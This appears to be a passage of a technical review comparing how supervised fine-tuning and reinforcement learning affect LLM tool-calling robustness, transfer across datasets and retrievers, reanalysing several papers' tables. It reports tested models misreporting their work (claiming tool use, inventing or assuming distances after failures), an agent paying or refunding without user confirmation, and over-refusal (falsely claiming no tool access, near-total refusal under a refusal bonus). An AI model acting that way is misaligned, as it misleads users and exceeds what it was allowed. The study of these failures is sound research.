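| Action | Random name: `Tool_c3d8` | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Action | Trap: a familiar name whose description now rules out its old use | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Action | Changed rule: a price multiplier of 0.5 becomes 0.1 | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Action | Shortcut: one new tool does the work of two | 28.7 | 81.0 | 90.2 |
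| Action | Reversed order: phone-to-name becomes name-to-phone | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Observation | New format: plain text in place of JSON | 29.3 | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Observation | Null return: the tool returns nothing, but a spare tool works | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Observation | Error return: "This tool is unavailable now", but a spare tool works | 22.2 | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| Observation | New value: an error message asks for `mode=3` | 29.5 | 57.6 | 83.7 |
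| Observation | New tool: an error message names a replacement | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Domain | Place lookup becomes medical registration | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

When a test alters one tool at a time, the figure is an average over three tools, or two for the changed rule. Each score covers all 880 tasks, including those that never need the altered tool, so the effect on tasks that need it is larger than the table shows.

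Both final checkpoints beat the untrained model in every row. Changing the argument key or the result format made almost no difference to either.

The query tests are the only ones where SFT did better than RL. Padding the request lowered the RL model's score by 30 points and the SFT model's by 7. The rewriting may have removed details from some requests, but both models received the same requests. Lv and colleagues mostly present RL as the more robust method, and their explanation for its robustness doesn't account for this result.

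### The reported "deltas" are percentages

The paper's summary table gives the SFT model an accuracy "delta" of −67.7 on the trap test after 200 steps. That can't be a drop in percentage points, because the model scored only 65.6% to begin with. The appendix shows where the figure comes from. With the adult-ticket tool turned into a trap, accuracy was 21.1%, which is 32.2% of 65.6%. The delta is therefore the proportional change:

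delta = 100 × (A(Δ(I)) / A(I) − 1)

In percentage points, the drop is 44. The choice of unit matters when comparing models that start from very different scores, as these results for the adult-ticket trap show:

| Checkpoint | Unaltered (%) | Trap (%) | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.3 | 20.6 | 9 | 30% |
| SFT, 200 steps | 65.6 | 21.1 | 44 | 68% |
| SFT, 800 steps | 82.3 | 40.8 | 41 | 50% |
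| RL, 280 steps | 91.4 | 64.3 | 27 | 30% |

After 200 steps of SFT, the trap removes nearly all of the gain from training. After 800 steps, the SFT model loses almost as many points but ends up with twice the untrained model's score. The RL model loses three times as many points as the untrained model, but both lose the same share of their accuracy. For choosing which model to deploy, the second column of scores matters most, and there RL is well ahead and the untrained model is last.

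The summary table is misleading in two other ways. Its trap column covers only the adult-ticket tool, which was the worst of the three for the SFT model. The column that should show reversed tool order contains the figures for the medical domain. In the appendix, the SFT model loses 74% of its accuracy under reversed order after 200 steps and 52% after 800, whereas the summary table lists 40% and 28%.

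The 200-step checkpoint is also an unreliable baseline. Its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% when the argument key changed, and to 74.8% when the result format changed, though neither change makes the tasks easier. By 800 steps, each change moved the score by less than a percentage point, so the later checkpoints are more reliable baselines.

### Attachment to familiar names

Lv and colleagues argue that SFT teaches a model to associate a kind of request with a tool's name, so it stops using the tool's description. They call this symbolic anchoring. They argue that RL pushes the model towards using descriptions because bad calls lower its reward.

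The trap gives the most direct evidence for this. In the adult-ticket version, `get_adult_cost_by_name` stays in the list, but its description limits it to calculating service fees. A new tool, `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, returns the ticket price. The forbidden tool's share of calls was 1.6 for the untrained model, 23.4 for the final SFT model and 4.8 for the final RL model. These figures appear to be percentages of all calls, though the paper doesn't state the unit. So SFT made the model call the forbidden tool much more often than it did before training.

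The RL model seldom called the forbidden tool but still lost 27 points, apparently because it didn't always find the replacement. It made fewer calls per task (2.4, compared with 2.7 on unaltered tasks), so it may sometimes have skipped the price lookup.

A call to a trap tool also doesn't always mean that the model ignored the description. In one version, the distance tool's description says that it returns a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, for testing connections. A trained model repeated this in its reasoning, called the tool with the coordinates of those two cities, and gave the user the constant that the tool returned.

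A small edit to a tool's name can lower a model's score more than a complete rewrite of the name. Changing `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` lowered the final SFT model's score from 82.3% to 66.9%, while changing it to `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` lowered it only to 78.5%. A nearly identical name may make the model more likely to use the old one. But small edits to the other two names lowered the score by less than a point each, so the effect could be specific to this tool. In a recorded example where a tool was renamed `search_for_map_coordinates`, the SFT model called it by its old name, received an error, and passed invented coordinates to the distance tool.

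The tests with random names give weaker support for the idea that SFT created the problem. When one tool name at a time was replaced with a random one, the untrained model kept 76% of its accuracy, the SFT model 79% and the RL model 94%. By this measure, SFT barely changed the model's sensitivity to random names, and RL reduced it. The rise in the SFT model's invalid calls is evidence that SFT did increase it. Their rate went from 0.1% to 9.5% when the distance tool had a random name, though the untrained model's rate was higher, at 19%.

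This fits with Liu and colleagues' tests of general-purpose models, in which meaningless names badly hurt only Qwen2.5-7B, the model that Lv and colleagues trained. Part of the weakness was therefore present before fine-tuning, and a more robust base model might have lost less performance with the same SFT.

The paper also states that robustness declines as training goes on. The appendix results for SFT are mixed. On the adult-ticket trap, accuracy rose from 21.1% at 200 steps to 40.8% at 800, and the share of accuracy lost shrank, but on the distance trap that share grew from 22% to 37%. For RL, the claim holds on the traps if robustness means the share of accuracy kept, which fell for all three tools between 40 and 280 steps. Accuracy on those traps still rose because the model's general ability improved faster than that share fell.

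### Reading what a tool returns

Four of the observation tests make a tool fail, with increasingly helpful output. A null return gives no explanation, an error return indicates that the tool is unavailable, and the two redirection tests return exact instructions for what to do instead. A model that uses its tool results should do better as the output gets clearer.

The RL model scored 62.5% with null returns, 67.7% with errors, and 89.1% when the error named a replacement tool, close to its 91.4% on unaltered tasks. The SFT model scored 55.2%, 55.3% and 57.3% on the same three tests, so naming a replacement tool raised its score by only about two points over null returns.

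To see how quickly models adapt, Lv and colleagues use an "active exploration score",

AES = e^−(n_old − 1)

where n_old is the number of times the model makes the invalid attempt. Changing course after one failure gives 1, and making the same mistake twice gives 0.37. The SFT model averages exactly zero on some tests, which the formula can't produce, so the researchers presumably also gave zero when a model never tried the alternative.

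| Average AES | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message names a new tool | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Message gives a new value | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The untrained model already followed redirections nearly every time. It lost most of that ability after SFT but kept it after RL. This is stronger evidence of harm from fine-tuning than any of the accuracy figures, although the SFT model still gave more right answers overall because it was much better at the rest of the task.

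The SFT model can notice feedback and still fail to use it correctly. In one recorded attempt, the distance tool returned an error stating that it now required `mode=3`. The SFT model mentioned the new mode, invented a meaning for it (that one of the two points was now the main one), and then looked up a phone number. The RL model repeated its call with the new value. But fast adaptation doesn't guarantee a right answer. On the distance-tool test, the RL model's AES stayed at about 1 from step 160 to step 240 while its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 67.5%.

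Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The SFT examples contain only successful runs, in which every result confirms the plan, so they never show the model that a result can change what it should do next. During RL, the model makes its own mistakes and receives error codes. This explanation is plausible, but it means the comparison isn't purely between two methods, because the RL model had practice with errors that the SFT model never saw.

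### New rules, shortcuts and a reversed order

In the changed-rule test, a tool keeps its name and arguments, but its description gives a new formula. The adult-ticket tool used to return half the original price and now returns a tenth, so when a user asks for the original price, the model has to divide the result by 0.1. The RL model lost no accuracy, while the SFT model dropped by about 10 points on average over the two ticket tools. In one example, the tool returned 18.8, and the SFT model correctly wrote that it should divide by 0.1 but then answered 94.0 instead of 188. The paper attributes the error to the old adult multiplier of 0.5, but 94.0 is 18.8 divided by 0.2, the old multiplier for child tickets.

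The shortcut test adds tools such as `get_tel_by_name`, which does in one call what previously took two. Accuracy barely changed, presumably because the two-call route still worked. The new tools accounted for about 15% of the untrained model's calls on average, 8% of the RL model's and less than 1% of the SFT model's. Both kinds of training made the model less likely to use a better tool that appeared later, which accuracy alone would not show.

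Reversing the ring of lookups caused the largest losses for both trained models. A tool that had found a name from a phone number now found a phone number from a name, and the descriptions stated the new inputs and outputs. The RL model's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 43.6%. Some names changed too, but new names alone lowered the RL model's accuracy only slightly, so the reversed order must account for most of the drop. Lv and colleagues report that both models often acted as if the old order still applied.

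This is also the only test in which a fine-tuned checkpoint got fewer right answers than the model did before fine-tuning. The SFT model scored 20.2% before training, then 16.9%, 13.4% and 15.1% at 200, 400 and 600 steps. This is case B from earlier, where the developer would do better without the fine-tuning. At 800 steps the score jumped to 39.7%, though accuracy on unaltered tasks had hardly changed since step 600. Such a sudden change suggests that any single checkpoint's score on this test is unreliable.

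The medical tasks keep the original order and replace everything else. For example, `search_map_coordinates` becomes `get_medical_facility_coords`, and the adult-ticket tool becomes a check-up cost tool. The RL model kept 96% of its accuracy and the SFT model kept 72%. Since each new tool matches an old one exactly, the change is closer to renaming all twelve tools at once than to learning a new field.

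### When no tool can do the job

Two further tests make a task impossible, one by removing a necessary detail from the request and the other by making a necessary tool return a fatal error when no substitute is available. In both, the model should tell the user that the task can't be done. A separate language model, Doubao, read each record and judged whether the tested model had refused.

After fatal errors, the untrained model refused 12.2% of the time, compared with 0.0% to 0.3% for the SFT checkpoints. The RL model's rate appears only in a chart, and Lv and colleagues describe it as limited.

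The two trained models tended to fail in different ways. When the distance tool returned "The tool is not available", the SFT model reported using the tool and gave the distance as 10,343.2 metres. The RL model correctly reported that the tool was unavailable, but then proposed to "assume the distance is approximately 10000 meters" and gave that as its answer. In another attempt, the RL model correctly answered that it couldn't calculate the distance. When the request was missing a detail, the SFT model falsely reported using a tool without calling one.

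General-purpose models can do much better when a tool reports its failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced models to call a tool that never returned a usable value. Their main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered dishonestly in at most 1.2% of cases when the tool signalled an error, but in 45.3% when the tool reported success with the value blanked out. The fatal errors in the OpenAgent test were all signalled, which is the easier case. So not every language model would make up a distance after such an error, though Gemini is probably much larger than Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely refused even before training.

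Lv and colleagues attribute the RL model's behaviour to its reward. Every training task had an answer and the reward had no term for refusing, so the model might get the 0.8 for accuracy by guessing but could never get it by refusing. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not test it by training a second RL model with a reward for correct refusals.

Outside evidence gives it some support. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested Search-R1, a search agent whose RL reward likewise gave no credit for answering "unknown". Even when the search tool itself returned a refusal, Search-R1 abstained in under 1% of episodes. However, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained in only 3.2% under the same conditions, so rarely abstaining isn't unique to agents with that reward. The reward can still strongly influence refusal. In one experiment in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a flat bonus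 of just 0.05 for refusing led a search agent to refuse 99.9% of the time, so adding a reward term for refusal is evidently not enough to teach a model when to refuse.

### How far the explanation goes

According to the paper's lay summary, SFT tends to memorise fixed patterns of tool use, while RL adapts better but may force an answer. The behaviour is well documented, since the SFT model's calls to forbidden tools, low exploration scores and near-total failure to refuse were all measured over many tasks. The claim that the RL model notices errors before making up an answer has weaker support, because the paper describes the rate of awareness as high and gives examples, but doesn't report the number.

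The causes are inferred, since the researchers did not look inside the model for stored names or expose both methods to the same failures during training. Their remedy, adding disrupted examples to the SFT data, raised refusals after fatal errors to at least 97.8% at every checkpoint, so the lack of such examples may matter more than the choice of SFT.

The results also come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one small sandbox, with the same twelve tools in training and in the unaltered test. Such narrow training makes it easy for a model to memorise. SFT might cause much smaller losses in a model trained on thousands of different tools, and in Laskar and colleagues' transfer tests between datasets, RL had only a modest advantage. The OpenAgent paper reports no repeated training runs, so differences of a few points between checkpoints may be due to chance.

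Lv and colleagues checked whether the simulated tools caused these results. They replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service from Amap, a Chinese mapping company, and retrained both models. The same patterns appeared, including the SFT model's near-zero refusal rate, but the other eleven tools were still simulated. *When Simulation Lies* covers 21 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters where the size is public. Changes to what the models observed lowered accuracy by less than 5%, while changes to how the environment responded to their actions lowered it by roughly 30%. These results suggest that failing or altered tools cause problems for many models besides Qwen2.5-7B, but they don't show how much of the problem comes from fine-tuning.

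## Training on one dataset and testing on another

The OpenAgent experiment changed its twelve tools in known ways, so each drop in accuracy had a fairly clear cause. Developers often train a model on a public collection of example calls, then release it to users who have different tools, requests and expectations about when the model should not call a tool. Researchers imitate this by training on one dataset and testing on another. These tests can cover thousands of tools, but the results are harder to explain because so much changes at once.

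### Three corpora with different habits

Laskar and colleagues at Dialpad, a business communications company, used three public corpora. Before splitting the data, they removed near-duplicates so that the test sets would not contain near-copies of training examples. This removed 65,256 examples from Glaive, more than half of that corpus.

| | xLAM | ToolACE | Glaive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 56,443 | 9,715 | 46,204 |
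| Conversations with several turns | 0% | 4.5% | 92.6% |
| Parallel calls | 54.2% | 17.2% | 0% |
| No call, or a refusal | 0% | 56.1% | 73.3% |
| Average calls per example | 1.69 | 0.79 | 0.34 |

Parallel calls are several tool calls in one reply, such as requests for the tides at Whitby and Scarborough. Every xLAM example requires at least one call, and many require more. Glaive is mostly ordinary conversation, and none of its examples require parallel calls.

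The researchers trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on each corpus and on a mixture of all three. They used three methods: SFT with LoRA, GRPO, and SFT on half the data followed by GRPO on the other half. They tested each of the 72 resulting models on 1,000 held-out examples from each corpus. They scored replies by exact match, which requires a reply to reproduce every reference call.

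### SFT at home, GRPO away

When the training and test examples came from the same corpus, SFT beat the untrained model in all 18 settings and was the best method in 15. In the other three, all on Glaive, another method beat it by 0.2 to 1.2 points. The two-stage sequence was best in only one setting and scored below the untrained model in three.

GRPO may have trailed on xLAM partly because its reward gives partial credit. The paper describes the reward and the metric as matching because they share a scoring function, but they can score the same reply very differently. If a request needs two calls and the model writes only one, correctly, the reward is 0.85 (0.2 for format, 0.15 for half the tool names and 0.5 for the arguments), while the exact-match score is zero.

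The next table averages accuracy over the six model sizes, in per cent.

| Training data | xLAM test: SFT | GRPO | ToolACE test: SFT | GRPO | Glaive test: SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 73.7 | 73.7 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 44.1 | 44.1 |
| xLAM | 87.8 | 83.2 | 25.8 | 28.2 | 42.5 | 44.4 |
| ToolACE | 75.3 | 62.6 | 30.5 | 27.0 | 43.8 | 44.3 |
| Glaive | 64.8 | 76.5 | 23.2 | 28.0 | 46.7 | 46.3 |
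| Mixture | 82.5 | 81.6 | 30.2 | 29.3 | 45.9 | 46.1 |

Laskar and colleagues report that GRPO was the best method in 29 of 54 transfer settings, SFT in 19 and the sequence in 6. On average, GRPO led SFT by less than one point. But 18 of those settings used the mixture, which contains training examples from all three corpora. Without them, GRPO scored highest outright in 25 of 36 settings and led SFT by an average of 1.4 points.

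That average includes two large differences that nearly cancel out. GRPO was about 12 points better than SFT for models trained on Glaive and tested on xLAM, but about 13 points worse for models trained on ToolACE and tested on xLAM. The average therefore understates how much the choice of method mattered for these two pairs.

Comparing each model with its untrained version gives GRPO a clearer advantage. In the 36 settings without the mixture, SFT lowered the model's score 24 times and GRPO lowered it 6 times. Many of these losses are only a point or two, though, which is close to the standard error of about 1.3 to 1.6 points for a test of 1,000 examples. GRPO also used much more compute per example, and the study doesn't compare the methods at equal compute.

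The best scores in the study are 33.1% on ToolACE and 48.3% on Glaive. A model that never called a tool should score higher, about 56% on ToolACE and 73% on Glaive, if the test sets have about the same share of no-call examples as the training sets and exact match gives credit for correctly making no call. The paper doesn't explain the low scores, which are safer to use for comparing models than as estimates of how often a model behaves correctly.

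### When fine-tuning leaves a model worse off

SFT on Glaive lowered the average xLAM score from 73.7% to 64.8%, which is another case B. Nearly all of the damage was in the smaller models:

| Model size | Untrained, on xLAM | After SFT on Glaive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 66.0 | 45.5 |
| 1.7B | 68.1 | 43.5 |
| 4B | 76.6 | 68.4 |
| 8B | 75.3 | 74.4 |
| 14B | 77.8 | 76.7 |
| 32B | 78.3 | 80.5 |

Laskar and colleagues suggest that Glaive's narrow, largely single-call format transfers badly. The scores of the two smallest models fit this explanation. About 46% of xLAM examples need only one call, so a model that never wrote more than one could score at most about 46%. But training on Glaive also teaches models to make no call in most conversations, and a model that learned to call tools too rarely would also lose accuracy on xLAM. The paper doesn't count missing calls or refusals separately, so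 its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Training with GRPO on ToolACE lowered xLAM scores at three of the six model sizes. The models with 0.6, 4 and 32 billion parameters scored 46.8%, 41.4% and 57.0%, far below their untrained scores, while the other three improved. The reward gives a full 1.0 for correctly making no call, so some runs may have learned to refuse too often. But Glaive has an even larger share of no-call examples, and GRPO on Glaive raised xLAM scores at every size. Unstable training seems as likely a cause as the dataset, and the study reports no repeated runs that would test this.

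The choice of reward can also determine whether RL raises or lowers the score. *TIER* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 1,240 examples and tested it on BFCL version 3, where the untrained model scored 64.3%. SFT lowered this to 61.5%. RL raised it to 68.9% with the paper's own reward and lowered it to 37.3% with another, called ToolRL. The ToolRL model still scored 84.1% on basic single-turn calls, but it declined irrelevant tools less than 1% of the time.

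### Mixing the corpora

The Dialpad mixture took up to 20,000 examples from each corpus. ToolACE had 9,715, so it made up about a fifth of the total. With SFT, the mixture's average scores were within about 5 points of the specialist model's on xLAM and within 1 point on the other two corpora. Training on the mixture beat the untrained model in 17 of 18 comparisons and was 0.2 points behind in the other. For a developer who expects requests like those in all three corpora, the mixture is the safest choice.

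The mixed model was trained on examples from every corpus in the test, so its 82.5% on xLAM doesn't show that mixing prepares a model for a source it wasn't trained on. To test that, one would need to train a model on two of the corpora and evaluate it on the third.

*OpenVisTool* (2026) reports a similar conflict between domains in tools for working with images. Training Qwen3.5-9B on any one of five domains improved its overall score, but training it only on visual search cut its score for turning a page image into HTML from 42.0 to 21.6. *OpenVisTool* attributes this drop to a habit of repeatedly cropping small regions, which suits search but not converting a whole page. Training on the full mixture of domains still improved the model substantially.

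### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Dialpad's results on the other two corpora follow the same order as its xLAM result, mentioned in the earlier comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning. The model's scores before training make that order more surprising. All figures are for the 4-billion-parameter model, tested on the corpus it trained on.

| | Untrained | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 76.6 | 88.0 | 80.4 |
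| ToolACE | 28.1 | 30.4 | 22.8 |
| Glaive | 45.3 | 47.6 | 44.1 |

On ToolACE and Glaive, full fine-tuning left the model worse at the kind of example it was trained on. The researchers' explanation is that LoRA preserves what the model already knew. Testing this directly would require measuring skills outside the training corpus, but they give no transfer scores for the fully tuned models.

LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning but learns new tasks less well. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a much older and smaller language model, on a series of tasks. Full fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9% on earlier tasks and LoRA only 0.6%, but full fine-tuning finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%. In the Dialpad test, LoRA did better even on the task being trained. That may be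 a real advantage for a model that already calls tools well, or it may reflect the training settings. Full fine-tuning used a learning rate a tenth as large as LoRA's, and the Dialpad paper doesn't report trying others.

### A study where outside scores rose

Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, report much more encouraging transfer. Their dataset has 17,540 tasks built on 3,571 working web services from 40 countries, with requests in 29 languages. They fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models with LoRA and tested them on three outside benchmarks. All 24 reported scores went up. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

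| Benchmark | Right tool: before | After | Right arguments: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NexusRaven | 64.8 | 90.6 | 49.7 | 60.0 |
| Seal-Tools | 65.9 | 89.9 | 58.4 | 76.2 |
| ToolAlpaca | 59.0 | 77.1 | 40.1 | 50.0 |

The metric accounts for some of the contrast with Dialpad. Zhang and Zhu's scores on the outside benchmarks are precision, the share of the model's predicted tools or arguments that are correct. If a user asks for the tides at Whitby and Scarborough and the model makes a correct call for Whitby but none for Scarborough, its precision is 100% and its exact-match score is zero. A model that had learned from Glaive to write one call at a time could therefore do well on Zhang and Zhu's measure and badly on Dialpad's. Zhang and Zhu report recall, which counts missing calls, only for their own test set.

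The starting models differ too. Qwen2.5 is a generation older than Qwen3, and before fine-tuning, the 7B model chose the right tool only about half the time on the new dataset's own test, so it had more to gain from any competent training. The new dataset is also more varied than Glaive in ways that seem to matter, with single, repeated, parallel and chained calls to thousands of services.

However, positive transfer doesn't require an older starting model. *FinToolSyn* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on financial conversations and raised its BFCL score by 3.9 points, with no change on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), training on tool data from other fields left a science agent 4.9 points below its untrained version, but training on one scientific discipline helped with others.

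Zhang and Zhu also ran a narrower test in which mainly the language changed. They trained models on only the English part of the data and tested them on requests in other languages. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's F1 score for correct arguments, which combines precision and recall, rose by 25 points, compared with 35 when the training data included every language. So most of what the model learned from English examples carried over. The full dataset was also larger, which may explain part of the 10-point difference.

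Their tests of existing models suggest output format can transfer badly even when tool choice transfers well. Watt-tool-8B, a tool-calling specialist, chose tools about as well as GPT-4o on the new dataset, but only 5.5% of its replies had the correct structure. It left out the written reasoning the format requires. The Dialpad study couldn't detect this kind of failure in its transfer scores because it converted all three corpora to one prompt and call format. The paper mentions separate runs on BFCL and another benchmark in each model's native format but gives no scores for them.

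### Changing only how the examples are labelled

When a model is trained on one dataset and tested on another, the tools, the requests and the rules for when to refuse all change together, so any of them could cause a drop in performance. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, came closer to isolating the effect of the refusal rules by training the same model on two versions of nearly the same data.

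The first version of the training data combined in-house office-assistant tasks with 15,001 conversations from public collections, including ToolACE. After supervised fine-tuning with LoRA on this data, Qwen3-4B solved 99% of the office tasks, up from 53%, but its score on BFCL's non-live items fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. It answered 374 of 400 simple Python requests without calling a tool, and in 255 of those answers it told the user that it had no access to the tool, even though the tool was in its prompt.

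The cause was a set of stock refusals in the public data, such as "I don't have access to tools that...". The researchers removed 1,751 conversations containing them, limited other examples that began without a tool call, and dropped one arithmetic question from their own tasks. Retrained on the same amount of data, the model scored 84.8%. The tools and formats had hardly changed, so most of the original loss must have come from how the examples handled refusal, a problem that was not visible in the near-perfect score on office tasks.

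Removing the refusals caused a smaller problem. Irrelevance detection fell from 88.8% in the untrained model to 75.0%, because every public conversation left in the data contained a call. When a user asked for an *external* rate of return, for example, the model called a tool that calculates the internal one. Kovalenko and Redchych then replaced 1,500 public examples with near misses, in which the available tools match the topic but can't do the job, so the model should decline. Irrelevance detection returned to 89.6% and the non-live score rose to 86.7%. But in a simulated online shop that wasn't in its training data, the model paid, cancelled or refunded without the user's confirmation 64 times in 547 tasks, up from 24.

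Other teams have also found that it matters how examples without calls are made and how many are used. *When2Call* (2025) paired tools with unrelated questions at random, and its 4-billion-parameter model then called tools too rarely. *Magnet* (2025) varied the share of irrelevance examples from 6.7% to 26.3% and got the best balance between declining and completing conversations at about 15% to 17%. That range probably isn't a general rule, because about 40% of the Dialpad mixture consists of examples without a call, by the corpus shares above, and models trained on it still did well on xLAM, where every request needs a call.

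### Loss and return in a theorem prover

Training unrelated to tools can also nearly eliminate a model's ability to call them. Goedel-Prover-V2 writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Its developers trained Qwen3-32B on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics to produce it. Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, found that this training reduced the model's score on BFCL's non-live items from 89.4% to 4.6%.

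The researchers first tried averaging the prover's weights with those of the original Qwen model. As Qwen's share rose, the merged model started calling tools again, but its proofs got worse. They then tried further SFT on records of tool use with a single tool, LeanSearch, which looks up theorems. Neither model could produce good records alone, so Qwen ran the searches and the prover wrote the final proof. The researchers kept only records whose proof passed Lean's check and used a theorem from the search.

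Training on just one hundred of these records raised the non-live score to 83.8%, although none involved weather services, databases or anything else in BFCL. Recovery was 0.93 by the formula in the first section. The hundred records were carefully selected, and the model went through them 128 times, compared with once for the full set of 18,000. Chung and colleagues argue that specialisation had suppressed the model's tool-calling skill without erasing it, because so few examples from such a different field could hardly have taught it from scratch.

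They also stress that the training calls had a different format from BFCL's, describing them as XML-style rather than JSON. But the difference looks much smaller in their own prompt, which asks for a JSON object with a name and arguments between a pair of tags. This is essentially the format that the Dialpad study used for Qwen3. The transfer to new tools and subjects is real, but the training records may have worked partly by getting the model to use a format it had already learned.

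Other abilities came back much less fully:

| BFCL category (%) | Qwen3-32B | Prover | + 100 records | + 1,000 | + 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-live calls | 89.4 | 4.6 | 83.8 | 83.5 | 80.2 |
| Irrelevance | 80.0 | 95.8 | 21.7 | 36.3 | 49.2 |
| Multi-turn, base | 63.5 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 27.5 | 9.5 |
| Multi-turn, missing function | 50.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The prover's 95.8% on irrelevance doesn't show that it could recognize unsuitable tools, since it hardly ever called any tool. After training on the hundred records, it called an unsuitable tool in nearly four cases out of five. The researchers attribute this to records that always include a search and never show the model declining one. That probably explains most of the problem, but it doesn't explain why irrelevance detection improved with more records of the same kind. The model mostly did not regain its tool use in multi-turn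 conversations. Recovery on the base multi-turn conversations was only 0.28 with 100 records, and 18,000 records gave a lower score than 1,000.

Calls that a grader can't parse may also account for part of a near-zero score. Saidzoda, Maxudov and colleagues (2026), in *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B*, measured this in a small model they trained on Tajik web text. Its accuracy on English tool calls fell from 76.6% to zero. When they rescored the same replies with a parser that accepted other call formats, the model got 35.2% after one pass through the text and 10.3% after two. The first pass had therefore removed both the expected format and about half of the underlying accuracy, and the second did further damage that the strict score didn't show. Later SFT, which included about 62,000 English tool-calling examples, restored the strict score to 77.2%, but correct refusals on 29 irrelevant requests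 fell from 62.1% to 31.0%. Chung and colleagues did not rescore the prover's replies in this way, so some of its apparent collapse may be due to format.

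## Changing the retriever or the source it searches

In nearly all the tests described so far, researchers chose which tools the model would see. In larger systems a retriever chooses them, and a company can replace it without changing the model or any tool. It can likewise replace the engine or documents behind a search tool. A new retriever can lower accuracy by changing which tools the model sees, while a new engine or document set can lower it by changing the search results.

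### Following one request through each

Suppose the harbour office now has 5,000 tools, and a user asks when high water falls at Whitby. A typical tool retriever turns the request into an embedding, compares it with an embedding of each tool's description, and puts the five closest schemas in the prompt. The model then picks a tool and fills in its arguments. If `get_tide_times` ranks sixth, the model never sees it and can at best decline the request. If it ranks third, the model can still wrongly choose `get_tide_height`. *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (2026) documents a real error of this kind. The request was for the running containers of a server called code-sandbox-mcp. The right tool was retrieved third, but the system chose a generic Docker tool.

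A retriever is usually necessary with thousands of tools. When the same researchers tried to list all 7,278 tools in the prompt, 4,023 did not fit.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how Search-R1, a search agent trained by RL, answers questions. The model writes a query, the retriever returns the passages most similar to it, and the model reads them before it searches again or answers. For example, if asked "Which river reaches the sea at the port where James Cook was apprenticed as a seaman?", the model could search for Cook's apprenticeship, read that it was in Whitby, search for Whitby's river and answer "the Esk".

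When the retriever or its source changes, the passage about Whitby may be missing from the document collection, or the search engine may rank it too low. The search may also return it alongside a passage about Staithes, where Cook first worked for a shopkeeper, and the model may use the wrong one. Because the search tool's schema stays the same, all the model's calls can be valid even when its answer is wrong.

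### Training with the documentation in the prompt

Gorilla, a 2023 model from Berkeley, introduced retriever-aware training. The researchers collected 1,645 APIs (programming interfaces, here lines of code that load a machine-learning model) from three public hubs and fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on requests paired with the right line of code. They trained one version with only the request in the prompt, and a retriever-aware version whose prompt also included the right API's documentation and an instruction to use it for reference.

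They then tested both versions with no document, with the top result from each of two real retrievers, and with the right document every time. The retrievers were BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and GPT-Index, which uses an OpenAI model. The figures are percentages of correct calls.

| Hub | Documents in training? | No document | BM25 | GPT-Index | Right document |
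|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | No | 71.68 | 11.28 | 28.10 | 45.58 |
| | Yes | 0 | 17.04 | 47.46 | 91.26 |
| TensorFlow Hub | No | 83.79 | 34.30 | 52.40 | 82.91 |
| | Yes | 0 | 41.89 | 64.96 | 94.16 |
| Torch Hub | No | 59.13 | 37.63 | 60.21 | 54.83 |
| | Yes | 0 | 40.32 | 61.82 | 67.20 |

Retriever-aware training gave the best results when the right document was always there. Without a document, the same model scored zero and invented an API almost every time. The model trained without documents had the opposite problem, since even the right document didn't help it. (The drop on HuggingFace from 71.68% to 45.58% may be overstated, because the paper's text reports a small gain there instead.)

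With GPT-Index, the retriever-aware model scored well below the model trained without documents, which answered from memory, on two of the three hubs. The researchers concluded that training without documents may be preferable when no good retriever is available. But they had split their data by request, so most of the APIs in the test probably appeared in training too. Memory would be much less useful for APIs released after training.

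The paper gives examples of that situation but no accuracy figures. When the researchers replaced one version of an image model with another in a document, Gorilla's call changed to match.

Gorilla's training data contained only correct documents, so it didn't train the model to reject incorrect ones. Some later training data is noisier. For example, *FinToolSyn* generated its financial conversations using a fixed tool list, semantic search, or semantic search plus neighbouring tools from a dependency graph. The tool lists could include irrelevant or redundant tools and change from turn to turn.

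### Separating retrieval misses from calling errors

Let r be the share of requests for which the retriever returns the right item. Let a₁ be the model's accuracy when that item is present, and a₀ its accuracy when it is absent. Overall accuracy is then

A = r·a₁ + (1 − r)·a₀

If the retriever returns the right item for a fraction r of queries, and the model answers correctly on a fraction a₁ of those queries and a₀ of the rest, the overall error rate is (1 − r)(1 − a₀) + r(1 − a₁). The first term is the rate of errors that follow a retrieval miss, and the second is the rate of errors the model makes when it has the right item.

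The retriever-aware model's HuggingFace scores show how this works. Out of 1,000 requests, it would get about 913 right with the correct document and 475 right with GPT-Index. Assume that it always fails without the right document, and that its accuracy with the right document is 0.913 whichever retriever supplies it. Then r = 0.475/0.913, or 0.52, and the 1,000 requests divide as follows:

| What happened with GPT-Index | Requests |
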